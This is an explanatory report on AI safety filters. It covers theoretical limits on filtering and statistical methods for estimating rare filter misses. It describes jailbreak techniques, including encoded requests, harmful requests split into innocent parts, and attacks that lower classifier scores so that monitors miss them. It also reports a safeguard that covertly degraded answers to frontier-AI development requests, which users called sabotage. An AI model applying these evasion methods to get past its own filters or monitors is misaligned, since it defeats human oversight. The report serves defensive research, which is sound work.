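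Three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic said that nobody had disclosed to it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This is weak evidence that there had been none, because anyone who used a jailbreak to cause harm would have had reason to keep quiet. According to a Semafor report that Financial Express summarises, US officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the method Amazon found. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic disputed the suggestion. No published evidence settles whether anyone else used the method.

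False alarms are easier to notice than misses because they affect people who want an answer and don't get one. Fable 5's users complained soon after its release that the safeguards were too broad. Some false alarms still go unreported because people may reword the request, give up, or not know that a safeguard affected their answer. Some complaints also come from people whose requests the filter was right to block.

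Fable 5 initially had a safeguard that identified requests related to developing frontier language models and made the answers less effective without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed this policy in the model's system card, a document describing its capabilities and safeguards. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's apology and its promise to make the safeguard visible. If the safeguard had stayed hidden, someone who received a poor answer to a harmless question would probably have blamed the model.

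Developers can also measure a reduction in false alarms more easily than a change in misses. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the filter on more detailed rules reduced these transfers by about 85%. Raising the threshold would also have reduced them, but with more misses. The company checked that the new filter still generally blocked harmful and sensitive research questions, but did not report a miss rate.

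Changing the rules can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms from its cybersecurity safeguards, partly because the model is now allowed to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. In June, most of the requests that the Amazon researchers got past the filter were for finding vulnerabilities. If they repeated their test under the new rules, many of those requests would no longer count as misses, even if the filter were no better at recognising disguised requests.

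Developers can look for requests their filters missed if they keep records of past conversations. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and it admitted that this hurt it with customers. For Fable 5.1, it let eligible customers choose no retention until a new system could store the data under the customers' control. This protects their privacy, but in the meantime Anthropic can't search those customers' past conversations for requests its filters missed.

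## Theoretical limits on what a filter can recognise

Developers can retrain a filter on the misses they find in past conversations, but some theoretical results imply that misses would remain even with unlimited training data. These results depend on how hard it is to work out what a text means, and on how much more the model or its user may know, or be able to compute, than the filter.

### Deciding what a program does

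In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish rules about a text's characters, such as a list of banned words, from rules about its meaning, such as a ban on instructions for committing a crime. Software can easily check text against a list of words, but a narrow content filter has to apply a rule about meaning. When the text is a computer program, as language model output often is, no algorithm can apply such a rule correctly every time.

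Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way when run, unless all programs or none behave that way. For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete the user's files only if the calculation ends. A filter that classified all such programs correctly could also determine which calculations end, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case.

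The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines and texts of limited length. They point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. The theorem also allows for a filter that catches every harmful program, as long as it raises some false alarms. Such a filter could block every program that it can't prove harmless, but it would block many harmless ones as well. The theorem has no direct consequences for forbidden prose, such as a description of an injury.

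### Answers in a code that the filter doesn't know

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result about texts of limited length, for filters that check only the model's output. They make three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer if the user describes it.
- A forbidden text is still forbidden after a transformation that the recipient can reverse.
- The filter doesn't know which transformations the recipient can reverse.

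Under these assumptions, the only consistent rules are to permit every output or none. Any forbidden sentence can be transformed into any permitted one, so a permitted sentence might be an encoded version of a forbidden one.

The theorem depends mainly on the second assumption, under which a sentence can be forbidden because of what its reader knows. A weather report would be forbidden if the reader and the model had agreed that it stood for something forbidden, and a filter that saw only the report couldn't detect this. But users normally have to describe the code in their prompt, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover a filter that reads the prompt together with the answer. They also note that the models of 2023 often made mistakes when transforming text. Later models make fewer, so the first assumption has become more realistic.

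One way to escape the result is to permit only a short list of approved sentence templates, since a coded answer would almost never match one. This might suit an assistant that schedules meetings, but it would make a general chatbot nearly useless.

### Harmless parts that combine

A filter can classify every text correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Glukhov and colleagues describe how a user can request several permitted pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. Malicious software, for instance, can consist of functions that each have ordinary uses. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect the combination, and more training wouldn't help, because each piece is permitted.

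To assemble a forbidden text from permitted pieces, the user must know which pieces to request and how they fit together. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a model that supplies letters is no help to someone who doesn't already know the text. Combining pieces is therefore most useful to people who have a plan but can't make the parts themselves.

Even a filter that permits only two different answers lets through one bit of information per conversation, so enough conversations could in theory convey any text. At eight bits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations, and the model would have to follow its instructions perfectly in all of them. A provider that monitors accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

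*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) describes an automated attack that splits a harmful question into innocent-looking ones and combines the answers. It proposes measuring how much forbidden information a user gains from all the answers together, instead of checking whether any single answer is forbidden. Its proposed defence limits this gain by withholding answers at random, with a probability that depends on how much they could reveal. This would also withhold some answers from people who ask the same questions for ordinary reasons.

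### What the cryptographic theorems prove

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove limits that depend on computing power. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but which others can solve only after a set amount of computing, even with many processors working in parallel. The best-known puzzle, from 1996, assumes that anyone who doesn't know the prime factors of a large number n needs about t squarings, one after another, to calculate

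**r^(2^t) mod n**

where r is a random number and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Nobody has proved this assumption, but cryptographers have relied on it for decades.

The theorem starts from any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough. If the puzzles are secure, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts with these properties:

- The adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful answers.
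- The model answers almost all the harmless prompts exactly as an ordinary model would.
- No prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the harmless ones much better than by guessing.

The filter's developers can query the model without limit during training, but once deployed, the filter has no access to the model's internals. More training data would not help, because the filter would still have too little time to uncover the prompt's hidden content.

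Ball and colleagues also prove versions for other filters. Several cover "polynomial-time" filters, which roughly means any filter that could feasibly run, including one more powerful than the model.

| Filter checks | Cryptographic assumption | Filters covered | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Time-lock puzzles | Much faster than the model | A specially constructed model |
| The prompt | One-way functions (easy to calculate, infeasible to reverse) | Any polynomial-time filter | The model shares a secret key with the attacker |
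| The prompt | Public-key encryption | Any polynomial-time filter | The model holds the private key to a public key that the attacker uses |
| The prompt and the answer | Time-lock puzzles | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | A specially constructed model, and harm that the filter can't evaluate in the time it has |

The theorem for output filters assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access, and that may take far longer to calculate than the filter can run. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. If the harm appears only after somebody carries out the plan, even a filter with access to both the prompt and the answer may have no efficient way to detect it.

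In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a version revised for a machine learning conference, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) add the assumption that one-way functions exist to the main theorem. They conclude that effective filtering needs access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model itself. This conclusion goes further than the theorems, which prove that certain filters fail for certain models, but not that filters with more computing power or access would succeed.

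### How far the theorems reach

The theorems prove that filtering fails for some models, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may seem contrived. In the 2025 proof, the model has a built-in list of harmful prompts and checks whether an incoming prompt hides one of them. They argue that an outside auditor who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every possible model. That is a fair point about auditors, but a developer needs a filter only for its own model and can choose how to train both.

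They also argue that flaws that look artificial in theory often turn out to matter. People had considered one weakness in Ethereum, a system for digital contracts, a theoretical curiosity until attackers used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. There is some evidence of this for language models too. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots by putting requests in a simple code. The article attributes the failures to filters, whereas Ball and colleagues describe the defeated safeguards as part of the models. The coded requests also looked unusual, so a filter could have blocked them without decoding, as Anthropic's input filter is trained to do. The prompts in the theorem look like ordinary text, which is much harder to achieve.

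"Much faster" also has a precise meaning in the main theorem. If the model needs about t steps per token, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that took far fewer than a million. A filter that always took a tenth of the model's time would fall outside the theorem for any such ε, because a fixed fraction of t eventually exceeds t^ε. Ball and colleagues point out that guard models are usually far smaller than the models they protect, but that alone doesn't mean the theorem applies to them.

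In the theorem for prompt filters, the answer is also in plain language, so an output filter could catch it. To get past that filter, the answer's harm must be too hard for the filter to detect. In the revised version, this condition compares the filter with whoever uses the answer. Someone who wants weapons instructions must eventually be able to read them, but could have a computer work on a disguised answer for a day, while a public chatbot's filter has to decide almost at once.

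None of the theorems gives a miss rate for real traffic or the effort needed to find an attack, and neither does a broader result by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A guardrail that refused everything would withstand them all, so the conclusion can apply only to systems that remain useful. NIST notes that the proof does not show attackers how to find such a prompt. In practice, Vassilev aims to make the search take more resources than attackers have, through constant red-teaming and updates.

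### A filter that can't understand the text

The main cryptographic theorem is based on the capability gap, which is the difference between what the generator and the filter can interpret. If the generator can interpret a language, code or technical hint that the filter can't, a user can use it to send the generator messages that the filter can't assess. The gap can grow whenever a developer improves the generator but keeps the old filter.

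Putting a low-compute filter in front of a stronger one doesn't remove the gap, since the stronger filter never receives a disguised request that the first one fails to flag. A probe on the generator's activations, like the one in Anthropic's final system, may do better. If the generator has decoded the request, the probe can use the result without decoding it again. The theorems for prompt filters don't cover a filter with access to the generator's activations.

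But a filter may also recognise forbidden content and still let it through. *Unread or Unenforced* (2026) separates these two failures by training a probe on a guard model's activations. If the probe can recover the content of an encoded prompt but the guard returns "safe", the guard's activations contained the information, but it didn't block the prompt. If the probe finds nothing, the guard may never have decoded the prompt. For ciphers, the most important case for the capability gap, the two guards tested blocked at most 2 prompts in 100, but the study could not establish whether either had decoded anything.

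*The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports large failures that a lack of ability did not seem to explain. Nine language models acted as monitors in a test where perfect accuracy was possible and a 20-line program could solve the task. They fell short of perfect accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points. More capable models did not do noticeably better, though a comparison of nine models could reveal only a large difference. When the researchers told seven of the models what to compare, their average accuracy rose from 59% to 84%. The better instructions removed about 60% of the shortfall, and a lack of ability could still explain the rest.

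### Long answers and damaged answers

A filter that can't catch every forbidden sentence might still prevent serious harm. A weapons project needs many detailed and correct answers, as Sharma and colleagues argued, and a long answer gives an output filter more chances to detect something. Suppose a filter catches only 10% of forbidden passages. If its errors were independent, it would miss every passage in a long answer containing 50 forbidden passages only 0.5% of the time.

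The filter's errors are rarely independent, though. A code that hides one passage from the filter will probably hide the other 49, and a user can also spread the passages over separate conversations. The length of the answer therefore helps the filter most against attacks that only partly conceal the content.

Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks reduced the usefulness of a model's answers by up to 91%, while others caused almost no loss. There was no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced usefulness. More capable models lost just as much in these tests.

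*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later found the opposite trend. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using harmless biology questions. More capable models lost less performance when jailbroken, and Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Most of these jailbreaks would not get past current production filters, and the attacks that do may degrade answers more. Even so, the result makes poor answers a weak safeguard, especially as AISI's automated attack on deployed classifiers reportedly caused no meaningful loss in performance.

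### Evidence that would decide the matter

How much the theorems matter for real filters depends on what causes most of the remaining misses. If the cause is the gap in capability between filter and model, a small filter will keep missing prompts disguised in new ways, however much its developers train it. If the cause is incomplete training or unclear rules, the theorems describe rare cases, and developers can keep making attacks harder without building filters as capable as their models.

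An experiment could test whether filters fail because they are less capable than the generator or because their training data is too narrow. It would vary only the filter's ability and keep the generator, the training data and the attackers the same. If the capability gap is the cause, attacks should take much longer to find as the filter approaches the generator's ability. A second experiment could train equally small filters on increasingly varied data. If more varied data made them much harder to defeat with kinds of disguise absent from their training, the gap would matter less than the theorems suggest.

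Developers could also examine the successful attacks they already have. For each one, they could test whether the filter's activations contained the forbidden content, and whether the same filter caught the attack after receiving clearer instructions. They would also need to measure the quality of the answers each attack produced, since an attack that defeats the filter but yields useless answers supports the theorem but adds little danger.

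## Measuring and finding failures too rare to meet by sampling

Studying successful attacks can show why a filter fails, but not how often it fails in use. The simplest way to estimate the failure rate is to draw random texts, have people label them and count the misses. For a good filter this takes a very large number of labels, so researchers have developed methods that need fewer labels but rely on stronger assumptions.

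### What a test without failures proves

If a filter has a true miss rate p, it catches all n forbidden texts in a random test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

**p ≈ 3 / n**

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. To show that a filter misses fewer than one forbidden text in a million, a developer therefore needs about three million labelled forbidden texts, and the filter has to catch them all. If it misses one, the developer needs about 4.7 million.

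Random samples also contain mostly permitted texts, which don't help measure the miss rate. The table shows how many random texts people would have to label to find enough forbidden ones.

| Miss rate to rule out | Forbidden texts needed, with no misses | Random texts to label at 2.4% prevalence | At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125,000 | 300 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.25 million | 3 billion |
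| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 125 million | 300 billion |

Bounding the failure rate after filtering takes fewer samples, because every delivered text counts as a trial. Finding no forbidden text among three million delivered texts would bound that rate below one in a million, however common forbidden texts were before filtering.

A small test with no failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested an alarm that gave no false alarms in 40 trials, and notes that its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 8.8%. This is higher than the 7.5% given by the formula above because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

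The 2022 injury filter missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, or 0.08%. The 95% limits for a count of two are 0.24 and 7.2 expected events. Divided by 2,447, these put the true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so it could be as low as an eighth of the measured rate or almost four times as high.

Showing that one filter is better than another takes even more data. If the true miss rates are 0.08% and 0.04%, an evaluator would need about 59,000 injurious snippets per filter for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if both filters judge the same snippets. Finding that many would mean labelling about 2.4 million random snippets, 24 times as many as the team had.

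### Giving every prompt its proper weight

The failure rate after filtering is harder to estimate when the system samples again whenever the filter blocks a completion. Ziegler and colleagues had a test set with one completion per prompt. Using the share of accepted completions that are injurious as the estimate gives too little weight to prompts whose completions the filter usually blocks, because these prompts rarely have an accepted completion in the test set. In use, the system keeps sampling until the filter accepts a completion for each prompt.

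Let a(x) be the chance that the filter accepts a completion of prompt x, and r(x) the chance that a completion is both injurious and accepted. The system delivers only accepted completions, so its failure rate on that prompt is r(x)/a(x). The overall failure rate is the average of this ratio over all prompts.

A test with one completion per prompt finds a miss on prompt x with probability r(x). If the evaluator counts each miss as 1/a(x) misses, the expected count is r(x)/a(x), which is the failure rate for that prompt. Accepted harmless completions get the same weight, so that each prompt has an expected total weight of a(x) · 1/a(x) = 1. The estimate is then

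**failure rate = (sum of 1/a(x) over missed injuries) / (sum of 1/a(x) over all accepted completions)**

Suppose 90% of prompts are peaceful and 10% are violent. The filter accepts 75% of completions for peaceful prompts, and 1 in 100,000 of those accepted is injurious. It accepts only 5% of completions for violent prompts, and 1 in 1,000 of those accepted is injurious. The true failure rate is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1 in 9,200. Simply dividing the number of injurious accepted completions by the number of all accepted completions would give about 1 in 58,000, which is more than six times too low, because less than 1% of accepted completions come from violent prompts.

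Ziegler and colleagues estimated a(x) by generating 100 more completions for each prompt and counting how many the filter accepted. The weights ranged from 1 to 100. The weighting made little difference in their test. The baseline filter's estimated failure rate was 0.0030% with weighting and works out to about 0.0028% without it.

The agreement was partly luck, since neither of the two misses came from a heavily weighted prompt. One miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about 0.1%. The published interval, 0 to 0.0070%, doesn't account for such a miss. The team calculated it by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the existing test data and so can only reuse the misses already found. They warn that the true uncertainty is probably larger.

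### When labels are wrong more often than the filter

Label errors matter more as failures become rarer. If a filter's true failure rate is one in a million and labellers wrongly mark one harmless text in 100,000 as forbidden, the test will show about ten false misses for each real one. In the injury test, the first two labellers disagreed on almost 200 times as many snippets as the filter missed. The third labeller must have corrected most of the errors, since only two snippets still counted as misses.

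Rechecking apparent misses takes little work because there are few of them. Forbidden texts that labellers marked as harmless are much harder to find, because any that the filter also accepted are mixed in with tens of thousands of correctly accepted texts. People and filters probably overlook some of the same texts, such as those that only hint at an injury, so labelling errors may hide the misses that the test is supposed to find.

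Machine-written test data have label errors too. Leong had GPT-4o paraphrase harmful prompts, and a manual check found that 14–20% of the results were refusals. In a test of miss rates, a filter that correctly accepted one of these refusals would appear to miss a harmful text.

### Labelling the suspicious texts first

An evaluator can use a second detector to decide which accepted texts people should label. Suppose a filter accepts a million texts, 100 of which are forbidden. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about one forbidden text. Now suppose a second detector flags 10,000 of the million texts, including 80 of the forbidden ones. If people label 5,000 flagged texts and 5,000 unflagged texts, they will find about 40 forbidden texts with the same number of labels.

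To estimate the total, the evaluator weights each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection. A miss among the flagged texts counts as 2, and a miss among the 990,000 unflagged texts counts as 198. The estimate is correct on average, at 100, but in about nine tests out of ten people would find no misses among the unflagged texts, and the estimate would be about 80.

The upper bound depends almost entirely on the unflagged texts. Finding no misses in 5,000 of them only shows that fewer than about 0.06% are forbidden, which allows for almost 600 more misses. So a second detector is a good way to collect failures for retraining, but it provides little evidence that few others remain.

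### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling applies the same weighting to texts that the evaluator generates. Instead of drawing from the distribution p of texts in ordinary use, the evaluator draws from another distribution q, in which failures are more common. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely its text is in ordinary use:

**failure rate = average over draws from q of [p(x) / q(x)] · fail(x)**

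where fail(x) is 1 if the filter fails on text x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a filter fails only on texts that contain a certain rare word, and then half the time. The word appears in one text in a million, so the failure rate is one in two million. The evaluator generates 1,000 texts in which the word appears half the time, without changing anything else. About 250 of them will be failures. Each has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5, or 0.000002, and the average over all 1,000 draws is one in two million.

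Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was that a particular token was the model's most likely next token after a random input. They used eight kinds of input, such as strings of English words or fragments of code, and chose events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually have missed the event.

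One of the importance sampling methods made individual tokens more common if they tended to raise the target's score. The other changed one token at a time and favoured changes that raised the score, so it could also find combinations of tokens that had an effect only together. Both clearly beat random sampling. The first was more accurate on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

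They measured accuracy with a penalty that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

**penalty = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1**

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This suits safety work, where an underestimate is the more dangerous error. But before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. Someone testing a new filter would have no known probabilities to fit the formula to, and the raw estimates would probably be less accurate.

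For an output filter, an evaluator could steer the generator towards violent text and calculate p(x) from the token probabilities without steering and q(x) from those with it. Over a long text, the weight p(x)/q(x) can become extreme. If steering doubles the probability of each of 30 tokens, the weight is about one in a billion, and a single text that steering made only slightly more likely can outweigh all the others. For an input filter, the problem is more basic because nobody knows the probability p(x) that a user will write a given message.

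Importance sampling also fails if the evaluator can't find any failures. Wu and Hilton point out that this makes importance sampling as hard as searching for adversarial examples. If the sampling distribution q almost never produces a disguise that nobody has thought of, the estimate will usually miss it, however many texts the evaluator draws.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies it to image classifiers. The method needs a score s that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure, with failure at s ≥ 0. For a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on, up to a last level of 0, the probability of failure is

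**P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂) · …**

The evaluator draws random inputs and sets the first level so that, say, 10% of them reach it. The evaluator then makes small random changes to those that reach it, rejecting any change that takes an input back below the level, and sets the next level so that 10% of the new set reach it. If six levels lead to a failure, its probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 independent inputs at each level, 6,000 evaluations would give an estimate with a standard error of about 23%. Random sampling would need about 18 million evaluations for the same precision. In practice, the error is larger because the inputs at each level are variations of those that reached the previous one.

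Ziegler and colleagues thought random sampling was probably the only unbiased way to measure a very low failure rate. They also thought some bias would be acceptable, and named this method as one to build on. The method is much harder to use on a text filter, because people would have to check at every level that the altered texts were still forbidden. The contractors who rewrote injurious snippets did something similar by hand, but their work gives no probability because they chose the changes deliberately.

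Splitting also assumes that failures can be reached gradually, through inputs that come closer and closer to failing. If a filter misses one odd phrasing completely but gives high scores to everything similar, few of the inputs that pass the early levels will lead to that phrasing, and the estimate will probably be too low.

### Extrapolating from what the test did show

Other methods try to estimate the probability of a failure without producing one. Wu and Hilton took the activations that a model computes just before its output and split each into two parts. They combined the first part from every input with the second part from every other input. This turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial activations, enough to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion.

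The calculation is right only if the two parts are independent. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose both parts take extreme values in the same 1% of texts, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, regardless of the other's sign. The parts are then uncorrelated, and both are extremely positive in 0.25% of texts. Treating them as independent gives 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, which is 100 times too low.

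In the 2024 tests, this method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random sampling. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on finding a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. The tests covered only small models and single tokens, so it is unclear whether the method would help with filters.

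Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a test. A prompt that looks safe after one answer may still produce a forbidden answer one time in 10,000. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score:

**ψ = −ln(−ln p)**

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line. If one prompt in n scores at least ψ, then

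**ln(1/n) = a·ψ + b**

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a test and extend the line to larger values of n. Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. From the first group to the second, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On the extended line, it falls by a quarter of its current value with every further tenfold increase in n. The forecast probability is therefore about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

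Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. For most of the tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than generating many answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores were too low 72% of the time.

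The average error was nevertheless 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more. The line depends on only ten prompts, so a slightly different sample can change a long forecast considerably.

For a filter, the elicitation probability would be the chance that a prompt produces forbidden text that the filter accepts. Small chances add up over many prompts, as they do over an attacker's many attempts. A developer can also use the fitted line to forecast the chance of at least one failure.

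The forecasts assume that the prompts users send come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model. If one user in a million has learned how to disguise prompts successfully, those prompts won't lie on a line fitted to ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and refit the line as new prompts arrive. That would help with gradual changes, but the first successful disguise could still come without warning.

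### Two detectors with the same blind spot

Agreement between detectors is weak evidence that both are right. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. An evaluator could similarly estimate the number of forbidden texts by multiplying the numbers that two detectors catch and dividing by the number that both catch.

Suppose there are 1,000 forbidden texts, and 200 of them use a disguise that neither detector recognises. Each detector independently catches 90% of the other 800, so each catches 720 and both catch 648. The estimated total is 720 × 720 / 648 = 800. This includes the ordinary texts that both detectors missed but omits the 200 disguised ones.

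The problem is worst when the same classifier blocks a model's harmful answers and counts those that remain. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, describes a small student project that did this. Abdulkadir acknowledges that any harmful answer the classifier mistakes for safe gets through the filter and is missing from the count. An automatic search for better settings could make this worse by favouring settings that produce more of these answers.

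The same setup can also make a filter look worse than it is. In one setting, Abdulkadir's filter replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or more with a refusal. The classifier still labeled 90% of jailbreak attempts as successful, down from 98% without the filter. It scored the prompt and answer together, so the harmful prompts probably led it to flag many of the refusals. With only 50 prompts, the 90% figure has an interval of about 78% to 97%. Finding out how many attacks worked would require independent human labels.

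A second detector can also stop working without anyone noticing. Leong asked three reasoning models to rate prompts for harm. With output limited to 16 tokens, none returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. If the software replaces missing scores with a default, the detector will seem to be running even though it isn't checking anything.

### Watching scores after release

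After release, developers rarely have labels for new texts, but they do have the filter's scores. A monitor can compare recent scores with a stored set from normal use. Leong, in a preprint from June 2026 that has since had several corrections, mainly used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

**D = largest difference, over all scores s, between the share of recent texts scoring at most s and the share of stored texts scoring at most s**

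The monitor raises an alarm when D passes a limit chosen from tests on unchanged traffic.

Leong tested the monitor on four filters with streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or known jailbreaks. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In 87% of them the alarm came after the change, and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 prompts, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change. This was an easy test, because the new prompts were mostly harmful and any filter that recognised them would give them much higher scores. It shows that the monitor can detect a sudden increase in harmful prompts that the filter already recognises, but not that it can detect a drop in the filter's accuracy.

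A harder test used 22 prompts that an automated attack had altered to get past one filter, based on the language model DeBERTa. That filter's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The monitor used only the filter's scores, which the attack had lowered to about 0.01, so the prompts looked like ordinary harmless ones. The 40 runs reused the same prompts, and a length limit cut the altered part from four of them, so 38 of 40 is not a reliable miss rate for such attacks in general. The monitor would still have the same weakness against any attack that makes scores look normal.

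Llama Guard gave the same 22 prompts an average score of 0.78, far above its usual 0.05 for harmless ones, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of the 40 runs. Leong therefore tried comparing the two filters' scores on each prompt. In a larger set, 49 attacked prompts had passed the DeBERTa filter, and 37 of them could be detected because Llama Guard's scores differed greatly from DeBERTa's. Comparison with a second DeBERTa filter, trained on the same data from a different starting point, detected 46. The attack had evidently exploited weaknesses specific to one trained model. Two filters trained on the same data might still both miss a rare phrasing that nobody had tuned against either of them.

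An attacker who knows about the second filter can target both. In a separate test, an attack on two closely related classifiers at once got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts they had originally flagged. The attacker had full access to both models, which users of a commercial service normally lack.

### Evidence spread over many requests

Somebody searching for a jailbreak usually sends many failed versions first. Suppose 1% of ordinary requests score just below the filter's threshold. Blocking all of them would add one percentage point to the false alarm rate, so the filter has to let each one through. But if 10 of one user's 50 requests score in that range, it is unlikely to be chance. If the requests were ordinary and independent, the probability would be less than one in ten billion.

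Real requests are not independent. A chemist, for example, may ask borderline questions all day, so a pattern like this is a reason for someone to review the account but doesn't prove an attack. An attacker can also spread the attempts over many accounts, which leaves only a faint change in overall traffic.

A monitor can detect a small change if it collects evidence for long enough. Suppose 5% of ordinary requests score above some level, and half of attackers' requests do. If attackers send 4% of the traffic, the overall share above that level rises from 5% to 6.8%. In 100 requests, this means about seven high scores instead of five, which often happens by chance. In 2,000 requests, it means 136 instead of 100, a difference of 3.7 standard deviations.

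One way to collect such evidence is a cumulative sum, which adds up how far each score exceeds its normal level and resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. In a simulation by Leong, this method detected attackers in at least 80% of streams when they sent only 4% of requests, though it needed about 930 requests. The monitor with a window of 100 requests reached the same detection rate only when attackers sent 20% of requests. The simulated attackers' scores were higher than normal, so both methods might miss attacks that lower scores.

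Ordinary changes in traffic can also set off these alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing and code, the window monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Choosing a new limit on similar mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The cumulative sum produced false alarms almost every time in one run on mixed traffic, but only 6.6% of the time in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong could not reconcile the two results, so developers would have to test the method on their own traffic before relying on it.
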